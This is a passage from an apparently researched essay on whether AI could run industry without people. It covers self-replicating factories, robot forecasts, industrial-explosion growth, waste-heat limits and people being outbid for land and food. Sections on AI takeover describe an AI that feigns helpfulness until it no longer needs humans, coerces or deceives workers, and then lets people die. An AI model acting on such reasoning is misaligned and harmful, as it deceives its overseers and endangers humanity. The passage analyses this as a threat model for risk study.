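*O* is the element's share of the factory's weight, *I* is its share of the soil's weight, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant can extract, which the group put at 93 per cent. Lunar soil is about 13 per cent iron, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of its weight to supply the iron. Copper makes up 14 parts per million of the soil, so a factory that was 0.1 per cent copper would need 75 kilograms of soil per kilogram to supply the copper. The same soil can supply every element, so the element with the highest *R* determines how much soil the factory needs.

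A factory that used the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would need nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. The lunar design used only 18 elements, which cut this to 45 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms of soil or less per kilogram of factory would supply over 90 per cent of the factory's weight. Getting the rest would take between 10 and 1,000 times as much soil, so the group suggested that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth might be cheaper. Engineers call these imports "vitamins". Freitas and Zachary's examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

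In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), Borgue and Hein designed a spacecraft that would copy itself at asteroids using current or near-term technology. It would print 47 of each copy's 70 kilograms from asteroid material, mostly frames and other mechanical parts. The other 23 kilograms, including the computers, sensors and solar cells, would come from Earth, because the machines that print electronics are heavy and hard to copy. A probe making ten copies would have to carry 230 kilograms of these parts, and copying would stop when they ran out. People on Earth would also handle some of the navigation.

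Measuring by weight makes such designs look more self-sufficient than they are. Two-thirds of a probe is useless if the missing third includes the computer. A factory that imports 5 per cent of its weight needs twice as many imports each time it doubles in size, and its supplier can stop the growth by withholding them.

An AI system that took over Earth's existing industry would not have this problem. Freitas and Zachary point out that the world economy already makes all the machines it uses, so the AI would lack only labour. Missing parts would matter more if it tried to build a small economy of its own, in space or hidden from people on Earth. Freitas and Zachary did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

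### What robots can do in 2026

Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500. Cotra believes manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but admits these are not very useful yet.

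The disagreement is about whether the robots' bodies or their software limits them. Cotra leans towards software, and Binder makes a good case for this. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld using two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work with such crude equipment, better control should let robots do it too.

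Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem as well. A human hand can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a cut finger heals. He also doubts that robots last long enough between repairs. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced one worker who cost $30 an hour. But a robot that broke down every week would do only about $5,000 worth of work between repairs, and would lose money if each repair cost more than that.

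The robots in a self-sufficient machine population would have to repair one another faster than they broke, though the population wouldn't have to make a profit. If each robot failed after 168 hours of work and needed 17 hours of robot labour to fix, including making the spare parts, the robots would spend about a tenth of their working time on repairs. If each repair took 168 hours, they would have no time for other work.

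Nearly automatic factories also date back decades. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open a plant where robots would build other robots. It planned to start with 100 supervisors and expand to a workforce of 200, less than a tenth of what an ordinary factory with the same output would need. Cotra says that in almost fully automated factories today, people still pick things up and put them down. Lee expects this pattern to continue, with machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and companies hiring people for the rest.

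### Forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Lee is cautious partly because he has misjudged how fast robots would spread before. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where small robots were delivering lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots still haven't spread everywhere. He thinks getting from a good prototype of a humanoid robot to 100 million or more reliable, affordable ones would take 10 to 20 years.

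How soon machines could keep running without people depends heavily on how many robots they would need. If manufacturers built 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have built 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen, ignoring any that wore out. Cotra's date therefore requires either faster growth or a fairly small robot workforce. Robots that never slept could work about four times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week, which would reduce the number needed. Binder thinks production could reach tens of millions within a few years of AI matching human cognitive work, because investors would fund it heavily, but he says nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

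Cotra also considers a route that needs few robots, in which very capable AI systems could direct people in laboratories to develop tiny self-copying machines based partly on biology. Lee accepts that this might work eventually but thinks it could take decades.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could produce at least something by themselves, however badly. Farming has not reached it, because output would fall to nothing if everyone stopped farming today. "Supremacy" is the point at which removing people would increase output, as it already does in chess. Machines could survive alone soon after reaching adequacy, provided they could replace parts as fast as the parts wore out. However, an AI that killed people at that stage would still lose most of its industry.

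### Who would be safe

An AI that depended on human labour would have a reason to protect its workers, but not everyone else. If it needed 50 million workers, they would make up about 0.6 per cent of humanity. Those workers would need farmers and doctors, and in the long run children to replace them, so the AI would need many more people than that. Lee's point about scattered mines and cables also suggests that an AI couldn't easily keep a few useful towns and abandon everywhere else. Even so, it would have no practical reason to feed people whose work it could do without. In Wu's worst case, machines first enslave people and later stop caring whether they die of famine or disease.

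An AI could rely on human workers without having their goodwill. Most people who maintain power lines or mine copper don't know which computers their work supports, and would carry on as long as someone paid them. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems without bodies could also get help through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later. Lee thinks AI systems could run a society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

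History gives some support to both his hope and his fear. Sugar planters in the eighteenth-century Caribbean depended completely on enslaved workers, yet worked so many of them to death that they had to keep buying more. In 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue rose up, and by 1804 they had founded Haiti. The planters' dependence gave the workers power only once enough of them acted at the same time. As automation reduces the number of people an AI needs, those people become easier to control. Cotra worries most about what happens when an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, because it might then manage with a few willing helpers or people it had coerced.

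### When the protection would end

An AI system with the goal of doing without people might not have to do much to achieve it. Cotra expects AI companies and chip factories to automate their own work as fast as they can, because this would make production faster and cheaper. A few jobs that only people could do might not slow the growth of production much. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers, because people whose jobs had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. Until machines could do those tasks too, people could still stop production by refusing to work.

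Nobody would know exactly when that power ended. Cotra expects a period when people do odd jobs throughout the industry and it's unclear how replaceable they are. The only sure test would be to remove everyone, and neither people nor a careful AI would want to try that. An AI that was unsure might keep people for years after it could have managed alone, though competition with another AI might push it to take the risk sooner.

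Until it was confident that it could keep running without people, an AI that wanted them gone would have good reason to be helpful and to encourage automation, so its behaviour during that time would be poor evidence of what it would do afterwards. It could take control much earlier, because it could rule people while still depending on them. But a machine that wanted to last could not safely let everyone die until it no longer needed them. If Cotra is right, that point is more likely than not to come by 2036. Lee's median estimate is around 2076.

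## How far industry could grow before Earth became unlivable

Once machines can build and run all the factories that make machines, the supply of workers no longer limits how fast industry can grow. Automated factories could then build more automated factories at an accelerating rate, which writers on AI call an industrial explosion. This growth could endanger people even if machines wanted nothing that people have, because nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat.

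### Three stages of growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how such growth might happen in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In their first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving each person advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a one-off tenfold gain in physical output.

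In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and growth compounds. In the third, very small machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the shortest plausible doubling time is days or weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot stage would start with a doubling time of about a year. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If the manufacturers had put all of that value into new factories, their capacity would have doubled in about two years, and Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could at least halve that time. They also consider a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. Building new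 factories in a hurry would lengthen this to between one and two years, but cheap AI labour might bring it back to about one.

Growth would speed up as robots became easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times for each doubling of the growth rate. Suppose it takes three. The first three doublings last a year each, the next three last six months each, and so on:

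3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

On paper the number of robots becomes infinite after six years. Energy, materials or space would have to stop the growth before then.

### Growth from input-output tables

Binder makes a more detailed estimate in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity and ore. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He assumes that machines do all the work but that production methods stay as they were in the United States in 2017.

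If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then for each kind of good:

output = goods used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + *g* × equipment in use

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest *g* that all the industries can sustain together. For example, if an economy's only product is machines, 100 machines might make 120 new ones a year. Production uses up 40 of the new machines, and another 10 replace worn-out ones. That leaves 70 to add to the original 100, so *g* is 0.7 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ *g*, or about a year.

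The table below shows Binder's results for factories that run day and night except during maintenance. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Cost included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials only | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
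| Nearly half of output going to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots and computers slow growth only a little because they would be a small part of what industry has to build. In another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets factories use older or less durable designs that are quicker to copy, and the doubling time falls to four to eight months.

In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17 per cent of output instead of today's 1 per cent. Binder thinks the change would take time, so total production would need several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two.

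The agreement between Binder's figure and Davidson and Hadshar's is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures come from comparing American output with the equipment that produces it, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for helping to suggest the method. However, the economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude from growth theory that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even without automating research.

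### Objections to yearly doubling

The growth described in this section depends on full automation. Binder says that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. If Lee is right that self-sufficient machines are probably about 50 years away, yearly doubling is a long way off too.

A reader in the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspects that chip factories would be the bottleneck, because they are complicated and take years to expand. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by building more chip factories in advance. But the problem may not show up in his tables, because they group advanced chips with simpler electronics, and he admits that he hasn't examined chip-making in detail.

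Industry could grow beyond what consumers would buy. Another reader objects that nobody needs a new car every other day, which is a good argument against yearly doubling in an economy that serves only consumers. But governments in an arms race could buy weapons without limit, and an AI system with an open-ended goal could use the factories itself, without customers.

Another reason for doubt comes from growth theory. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains that accelerating growth can turn into slowing growth if investment can't increase one essential input, such as land. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in equipment raises output by only 0.9 per cent because land is fixed. After equipment had grown 100-fold, its growth rate would be 37 per cent lower than at the start. A slowdown of that size would not prevent an industrial explosion.

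technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) goes further and argues that rapidly tightening thermodynamic limits rule out explosive growth altogether. This is right about growth that never ends. Whether it rules out the first few doublings depends on how far away the limits are.

### Sunlight and land

Earth receives about 9,000 times as much power in sunlight as the 20 terawatts that industry uses. On sunlight alone, industry could double its power use only about 13 times, even if collectors caught all the light and converted it perfectly.

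In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that a square metre of efficient solar panel in a sunny place would deliver about 40 watts, averaged over day and night. At that rate, panels covering an area about the size of Spain could supply all the energy industry uses now. Covering all of Earth's land would leave no farms or forests and supply about 6,000 TW, which is 300 times present use, or just over eight doublings. The true figure would be lower, since much of the land is cloudy or near the poles.

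Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a much higher ceiling. It says that solar power on Earth could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. That would be 60,000 TW, about twice the sunlight that falls on all the land, so panels would have to cover much of the sea as well and convert light far more efficiently than they do today.

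Nuclear fusion would need hardly any land. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that seawater holds enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion plants could burn, to meet present energy demand for 25 billion years. If engineers learned to use it, neither fuel nor land would limit industry for a long time, and the main limit would be heat.

### Waste heat

All the energy we use eventually becomes waste heat, which Earth must radiate to space. More efficient machines do more work per joule, but each joule still becomes heat. Earth settles at the temperature where it radiates as much energy as it receives, so extra heat from industry raises that temperature.

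Industry's waste heat currently has a tiny effect on Earth's overall temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts trapped by the greenhouse gases that people have added. However, waste heat already warms large, dense cities noticeably.

They calculate the warming Δ*T* from a simple balance between heat received and heat radiated:

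Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1]

*T*₀ is the present average temperature, 288 kelvins. *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, and *F* is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. Earth would warm by 3°C if *Q* reached about 10 watts per square metre, 250 times today's level. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) gives a matching figure of 3°C of warming if an extra 4 per cent of sunlight were collected in space and beamed to the ground.

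Both calculations leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that worried Lovelock and the darker ground and sea that melting ice uncovers. Balbi and Lingam say that their formula therefore underestimates the warming. Climate scientists have a better guide in the effect of carbon dioxide. Doubling the amount in the air traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre, and their central estimate is that this eventually warms Earth by about 3°C, feedbacks included. If a watt of waste heat has the same effect as a watt trapped by carbon dioxide, then 3°C takes

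3.7 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 90 times present energy use

The strength of the feedbacks is uncertain, so the likely range is about 70 to 110 times. The table gives both kinds of estimate for the levels of harm that Balbi and Lingam discuss. The last level is too far from today's climate for the simple rule with feedbacks to apply.

| Warming | Likely harm | Energy use without feedbacks | Energy use with feedbacks |
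|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of ecosystems | 510 times present | 185 times present |
| 12°C | Heat stress makes large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals | 1,050 times | 370 times |
| 42°C | Earth starts to lose its water to space | 4,300 times | – |

Warming would affect machines much less than people. A rise of 12°C would drive people out of much of the world. For a chip that has to stay below 90°C, the same rise would make the cooling equipment only about a sixth less effective. So machines that limited their waste heat only to protect their hardware would probably act too late to keep Earth livable for people.

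### Sixty-seven years to boiling

Nachtrieb and Smith ask how long growing energy use would take to raise Earth's surface to 100°C, which they call the Kelvin limit. If energy use grows at a steady rate *r*, the time to reach any limit is

*t* = *k* / *r*

where *k* is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present use. They put boiling at about 22,000 times present use, so *k* is 10. Electricity use by data centres has grown at a rate of about 0.15 a year over the last five years, and 10 ÷ 0.15 gives 67 years.

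The starting point is wrong for that growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith begin with 633 exajoules a year, which is all the energy people use. What grew at 15 per cent was the electricity used by data centres, about 1.5 per cent of the world's total in 2024. (They attribute all of it to AI, though data centres do other work too.) The International Energy Agency put this at 415 terawatt-hours, or 1.5 exajoules. It would have to grow 424-fold to reach 633 exajoules, and at the same rate that takes

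ln(424) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 40 years

Earth would then boil in about 107 years. The date still depends heavily on the growth rate. De Vries-Gao estimates that AI systems alone drew about 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024. If that grew by 50 per cent a year, the rate at which the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew in 2025, Earth would boil in about 44 years.

DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that 67 years is an upper bound, because Earth would become unlivable long before its surface reached 100°C. If all energy use grows at 15 per cent a year, the heat output that leads to 3°C of warming is only 30 years away. If the growth is applied only to data centres' energy use, as it should be, the figure is 70 years. The lower temperature limit and the smaller starting point nearly cancel out, so the estimate stays close to 67 years, but for 3°C of warming instead of boiling.

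Nachtrieb and Smith make a smaller error with temperature. Their result of 10 requires a starting temperature of 255 kelvins, or −18°C, which is Earth's temperature as measured by the heat it radiates to space. Greenhouse gases keep the surface warmer than the upper air, so this figure should not be compared with the temperature of a boiling surface. Using surface temperatures for both the start and the end halves the energy needed and brings boiling about five years closer.

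Their computer simulation ignores heat. In it, solar panels cover the land by about 2100, and fusion plants keep running until the deuterium runs out in about 2200. Even with the later starting point, the sea would have boiled about 70 years before the deuterium ran out.

An older forecast shows how risky it is to assume that fast growth will continue. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner assumed that energy use would keep growing by 7 per cent a year, as it had in Western economies, and predicted that waste heat would warm Earth by 1°C by about 2050. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, updated the forecast with data from the following decades, when growth had been closer to 2 per cent. They expect direct heating to become a serious problem between 2300 and 2400. The 15 per cent rate for data centres could fall in the same way,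 though growth in an industrial explosion would be much faster than 15 per cent.

### Fusion and solar power

Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in matter, so all of it adds heat to the planet. Sunlight that hits a solar panel would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. The panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat wherever somebody uses it, so solar power mostly moves heat from one place to another.

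Solar power adds heat only where panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels on a planet that reflects 30 per cent of the light it receives would add 0.3 joules of heat for every joule of power, compared with 1 joule for fusion.

Real panels do worse, because most of the extra light they absorb doesn't become electricity. Suppose a panel receives an average of 200 watts of light per square metre, reflects 10 per cent of it and delivers 40 watts as electricity.

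| Ground under the panel | Light the ground reflects | Extra heat absorbed | Heat added per joule of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark soil or forest | 15% | 10 watts | 0.25 joules |
| Pale desert | 35% | 50 watts | 1.25 joules |

In a bright desert, solar power could heat the planet slightly more than fusion would for the same electricity, though a fusion plant that made electricity from steam would also release a lot of waste heat. Builders can avoid much of the heating from solar panels by putting them on dark ground or by painting other surfaces white.

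If black panels covered the whole planet, Earth would absorb the light it now reflects and warm by about 27°C, even without climate feedbacks. Power beamed to Earth from collectors in space would add heat, just as fusion does. Industry could avoid that heating only by using the power in space too.

### Doubling every year or every ten years

The next table shows how long energy use would take to grow from 20 TW to each limit. A doubling time of 35 years corresponds to growth of 2 per cent a year, close to the recent average. The first and last rows apply to energy from sources such as fusion, which add all of it to the planet's heat.

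| Limit | Times present energy use | Doubling every year | Doubling every 10 years | Doubling every 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough heat for 3°C of warming | 90 | 6.5 years | 65 years | 230 years |
| Panels on all land | 300 | 8 years | 82 years | 290 years |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9,000 | 13 years | 131 years | 460 years |
| Boiling, on Nachtrieb and Smith's figure | 22,000 | 14 years | 144 years | 500 years |

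These times assume that energy use grows as fast as industry. If factories became ten times more energy-efficient, industry could double 3.3 more times before reaching the same limit, which would take 33 years at the slower pace but little more than three at the fastest.

If industry doubled every ten years, people would have decades to watch the problem grow, but if it doubled every year, it would produce only an eighth of the dangerous amount of heat three years before reaching the limit. The danger would also be harder to notice because the sea takes time to warm. In a rough calculation that counts only the top 70 metres of water, yearly doubling would take industry past 400 times its present energy use before the temperature had risen by 3°C. Governments took 13 years to get from the first scientific warning about the ozone layer, in 1974, to an agreement to protect it. In 13 years of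 yearly doubling, industry would grow from its present size to using all of Earth's sunlight.

Waste heat stops when the machines stop, but carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries. Fossil fuels now release about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each trillion tonnes warms Earth by about 0.45°C. If industry grew on its present mix of fuels, carbon dioxide alone would add 3°C in about 7 years if industry doubled every year, and in about 37 years if it doubled every ten years. Industry burns more fuel on the way to any given size if it grows more slowly, so at the slower rate carbon dioxide would cause that much warming nearly three decades before waste heat did.

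### What could stop growth sooner

Oil would run short first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that quadrupling the economy with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth to a doubling time of about 17 to 19 months, not counting construction delays and consumption.

Energy is also the slowest part of industry to copy, because today's solar panels take about a year to produce as much energy as went into making them. Binder designs a thin plastic panel that would last only a year but could produce the energy needed to make it, its batteries and its power lines in about ten days. Several of its parts have yet to work on a large scale. Supplying 100 TW this way, five times present use, would take more caesium and iodine than all known reserves contain. Supplying 1,000 TW would take about nine-tenths of the world's copper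 reserves. Engineers could use aluminium for much of the wiring and extract iodine from the sea, so these shortages seem more likely to make expansion expensive than to prevent it.

Nachtrieb and Smith write that electricity may become too expensive for AI services to make a profit, and that developers may run out of human-written text to train on, perhaps by 2032. Both could slow AI companies in the next few years, but they would do much less to slow machines that already did all the work of industry and built their own power stations.

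Laws could stop the growth at any point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares robots with fruit flies but notes that robots, unlike flies, would have to deal with property rights and planning permission. Binder expects such rules to cause delays but doubts they would last, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours.

A limit on heat would be especially hard to keep. Whoever runs a new fusion plant gets all of its power, while the heat spreads over the whole planet. If a hundred owners had equal shares of an industry that produced 90 times as much heat as today's, one owner that doubled its output would raise the eventual warming by only about 0.03°C. A single AI system in control of all industry could stop growth at whatever level it chose, but rival systems would need an agreement and a way to check that everyone was keeping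 to it.

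## Whether people would be outbid for power, land and food

Industry could buy up the land and power people need long before it heated the planet dangerously. Owners of land and power stations usually sell to whoever pays most. If machines take over the work people are paid for, people will have less to spend, and the companies that run the machines will have more. People could then lose farmland and electricity even if no one broke a law or wished them harm.

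### One hectare

At average yields, a hectare of farmland (about two and a half acres) grows roughly 3.5 tonnes of wheat a year. That is 12 million kilocalories, enough for about 16 people eating 2,000 a day. A poor field might feed 10 people and a better one 20.

Solar panels covering half of the same hectare, with gaps between the rows, would deliver an average of about 200 kilowatts at Binder's figure of 40 watts per square metre. That is more than 120 times the energy in the wheat, and enough to run about 110 H100 chips with their cooling.

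Suppose wheat sells for $200 a tonne and costs $500 a hectare to grow, which leaves the owner $200 a year. Suppose also that the panels cost $80,000 a year in loan payments and upkeep. The owner then earns more from panels once electricity sells for more than about 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table shows the price at which wheat would have to sell for the owner to keep farming.

| Price of electricity per kWh | Owner's yearly income from panels | Wheat price needed to keep the field | One person's wheat for a year at that price |
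|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | a loss of $9,900 | $140 a tonne, enough to cover farming costs | $30 |
| 5 cents | $7,600 | $2,300 a tonne | $500 |
| 6 cents | $25,100 | $7,300 a tonne | $1,570 |
| 10 cents | $95,200 | $27,300 a tonne | $5,900 |

The price of food barely affects when the owner switches from wheat to solar panels. If wheat doubled in price, the owner would make another $700 a year, or only 0.04 cents for each kilowatt-hour the panels could produce. With electricity at 5 cents, wheat would have to cost more than eleven times as much as it does now before growing it earned the owner more than the panels. Each person would then pay about $1.40 a day for wheat. Most people could afford that, but around 800 million live on less than $3 a day.

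AI companies could easily pay more for power. Cloud companies have charged around $2 an hour to rent an H100 chip, which uses about 1.75 kilowatt-hours in that time, so a rise in the price of power from 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about 9 cents to the hourly cost.

Farmland is protected for now because solar panels also work in deserts. As long as developers can build there, competition keeps electricity prices near the cost of panels and power lines, and the main advantage of a field is that it needs a shorter power line. Solar panels on all the world's cropland, about 1.6 billion hectares, would supply 320 terawatts, or 16 times all the energy people use now. The Sahara alone could supply about 180 terawatts. Machine industry would have to grow several-fold before it needed farmland everywhere, though fields near cities and power lines could be converted much sooner.

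A data centre takes up less land than the solar panels needed to power it. The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi will cover 10 square miles, according to Van de Graaf, so it will use about 2 megawatts per hectare. Running it on solar power would take roughly ten hectares of panels for each hectare of campus.

People who lost the field might still be able to eat. According to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), the United States may be able to replace farming with other sources of food before its reserves run out, though its large food stocks and strong industry make it unusually well placed. If microbes turned electricity into food at 10 per cent efficiency, feeding one person would take a kilowatt of continuous power. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $440 a year, not counting equipment. The hectare of panels could then feed 200 people instead of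 16, provided they could pay for its electricity.

### Wages and rents

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if AI can do all human work, wages will probably fall below what a person needs to stay alive. The argument uses a standard model of an economy's output, *Y*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (people plus AI), *K* is equipment and *W* is land. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, equipment and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker would add. Investment can increase labour and equipment, but not land.

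Suppose *c* is 0.1, meaning that a tenth of all income goes to landowners. If AI multiplies both labour and equipment by 1,000 while technology stays the same, the wage falls by half, because 1,000^(−0.1) is 0.5. Output rises about 500-fold, and so does the rent on each hectare. A worker could then rent a thousandth as much land as before with their wage.

Better technology raises wages and rents by the same proportion in this model, so it can't restore the worker's ability to rent land. It could still help by increasing the amount of food each hectare produces.

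Wages would fall faster if AI labour grew before there was enough equipment for it to use. If *a* is 0.6 and only labour grows 1,000-fold, wages drop by 94 per cent. Epoch AI thinks rapid innovation might keep wages up for many years but will eventually slow as it approaches physical limits. The article gives a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

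*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reaches a similar result with a different model. When a resource such as land or minerals is in fixed supply, wages start to fall at a lower level of automation than they otherwise would. But expensive land also encourages people to use less of it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives the example of skyscrapers and suggests that high land prices might eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth.

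### Companies that benefit nobody

In Pueyo's thought experiment about companies run by superintelligent software, governments leave markets alone and the software does exactly what the market rewards. Companies grow by reinvesting what they keep, and in a simplified version of his equation they keep:

production − wages − payments to owners and lenders − wear on equipment − taxes

Companies that reduce these costs grow faster and displace the others. Wages fall to the minimum that keeps people alive and working, or to nothing if machines do the work more cheaply. Dividends disappear too, because a company with no human owners, or one owned by other companies, can reinvest everything. In the end, companies produce mainly to help one another expand, which serves no purpose. Pueyo doesn't expect executives or shareholders to be spared.

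By Binder's figures, an automated economy would double every 14 months if it reinvested everything, but only every 26 months if people consumed nearly half its output. If two such economies started at the same size, the one that reinvested everything would be about 15 times as large as the other after ten years.

Bostrom argues that in an enormously rich economy, even a tiny share of income would make a person wealthy. Pueyo replies that this depends on what gets cheaper. If most of the growth is in online services while food remains scarce, a tiny share of income will buy a tiny amount of food. He compares this to the role of biofuels in recent famines.

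Existing companies give some reason to doubt that dividends would disappear. Many have paid them for generations without being driven out by rivals that pay none, because shareholders appoint the directors and can replace them. A company with no human owners also needs a legal system that lets it hold property. Pueyo's experiment leaves out most political limits on companies, so it doesn't show that those limits would fail.

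*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how nearly everyone could die without anyone intending to end humanity. In this scenario, humanoid robots become common from 2027, and some countries give them legal rights. By 2030 the robots are joining the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the main producers and consumers and most of the voters. Landowners in one region after another find solar panels more profitable than crops. Food runs short, and within a few years of the worldwide end of farming, most of the remaining people starve or die from other effects of the machine economy. Machines also kill some people who protest violently.

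The dates look much too early, since today's humanoid robots are few and not very useful. The assumption that robots can own property and vote is more important. If people still owned the land and made the laws, a high price for solar power would make landowners richer, and voters could stop the conversion of farms whenever food ran short.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people might lose that power even if robots cannot vote. The American economy serves people fairly well partly because consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending and workers receive about 60 per cent of income. Governments also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to provide what people want. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion,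 which would make the change harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. People might lack necessities even while entertainment is nearly free, perhaps because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on. Making each AI system do what its owner wants wouldn't prevent this, because an owner who put people's needs first could lose business to one who didn't.

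*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Governments can interrupt that progress, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt they will do so in time, and say nobody has a plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply that people would still have work even if machines were better at everything. The economics blog Noahpinion gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. An hour's appointment is worth $200 with a human doctor and $1,000 with an AI doctor, but the AI's computing power could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so it makes sense to hire the human doctor. She has a comparative advantage in medicine because she gives up less than the AI would by practicing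 it.

This works only if something limits the number of machines without also limiting people. Computing power could be such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. The essay acknowledges this with the example of horses, which could still pull things after cars arrived. Their numbers collapsed because people found more profitable uses for the land and labour that horses required. Similarly, if more energy could always produce more computing power, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford food.

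Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee adequate pay. Epoch AI points out that a person can have a job and still produce too little to buy enough food. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that wages would converge on the value of the computing needed to do the same work, which could be very low. At Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling, a brain's worth of computing would need 0.2 watts, or about 9 cents of electricity a year. A year's wheat for one person costs $43 at today's price. Chips and robot bodies would add to the machine's cost, but they would have to be expensive to raise it to the cost of the wheat.

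A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if a machine can replace a person using fewer physical resources, it makes more economic sense to use the person's food and energy to run machines.

A Noahpinion essay expresses the hope that computing will remain scarce. It cites Rock's law, by which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that energy is not the only limit on chips. This scarcity would do less to protect people from being outbid if machines learned to build chip factories themselves.

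### Living without wages

People could lose their wages and still be well off if they owned the machines. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much richer even as wages collapse, because people also have income from investments and other sources. (The three run a company that aims to automate work.)

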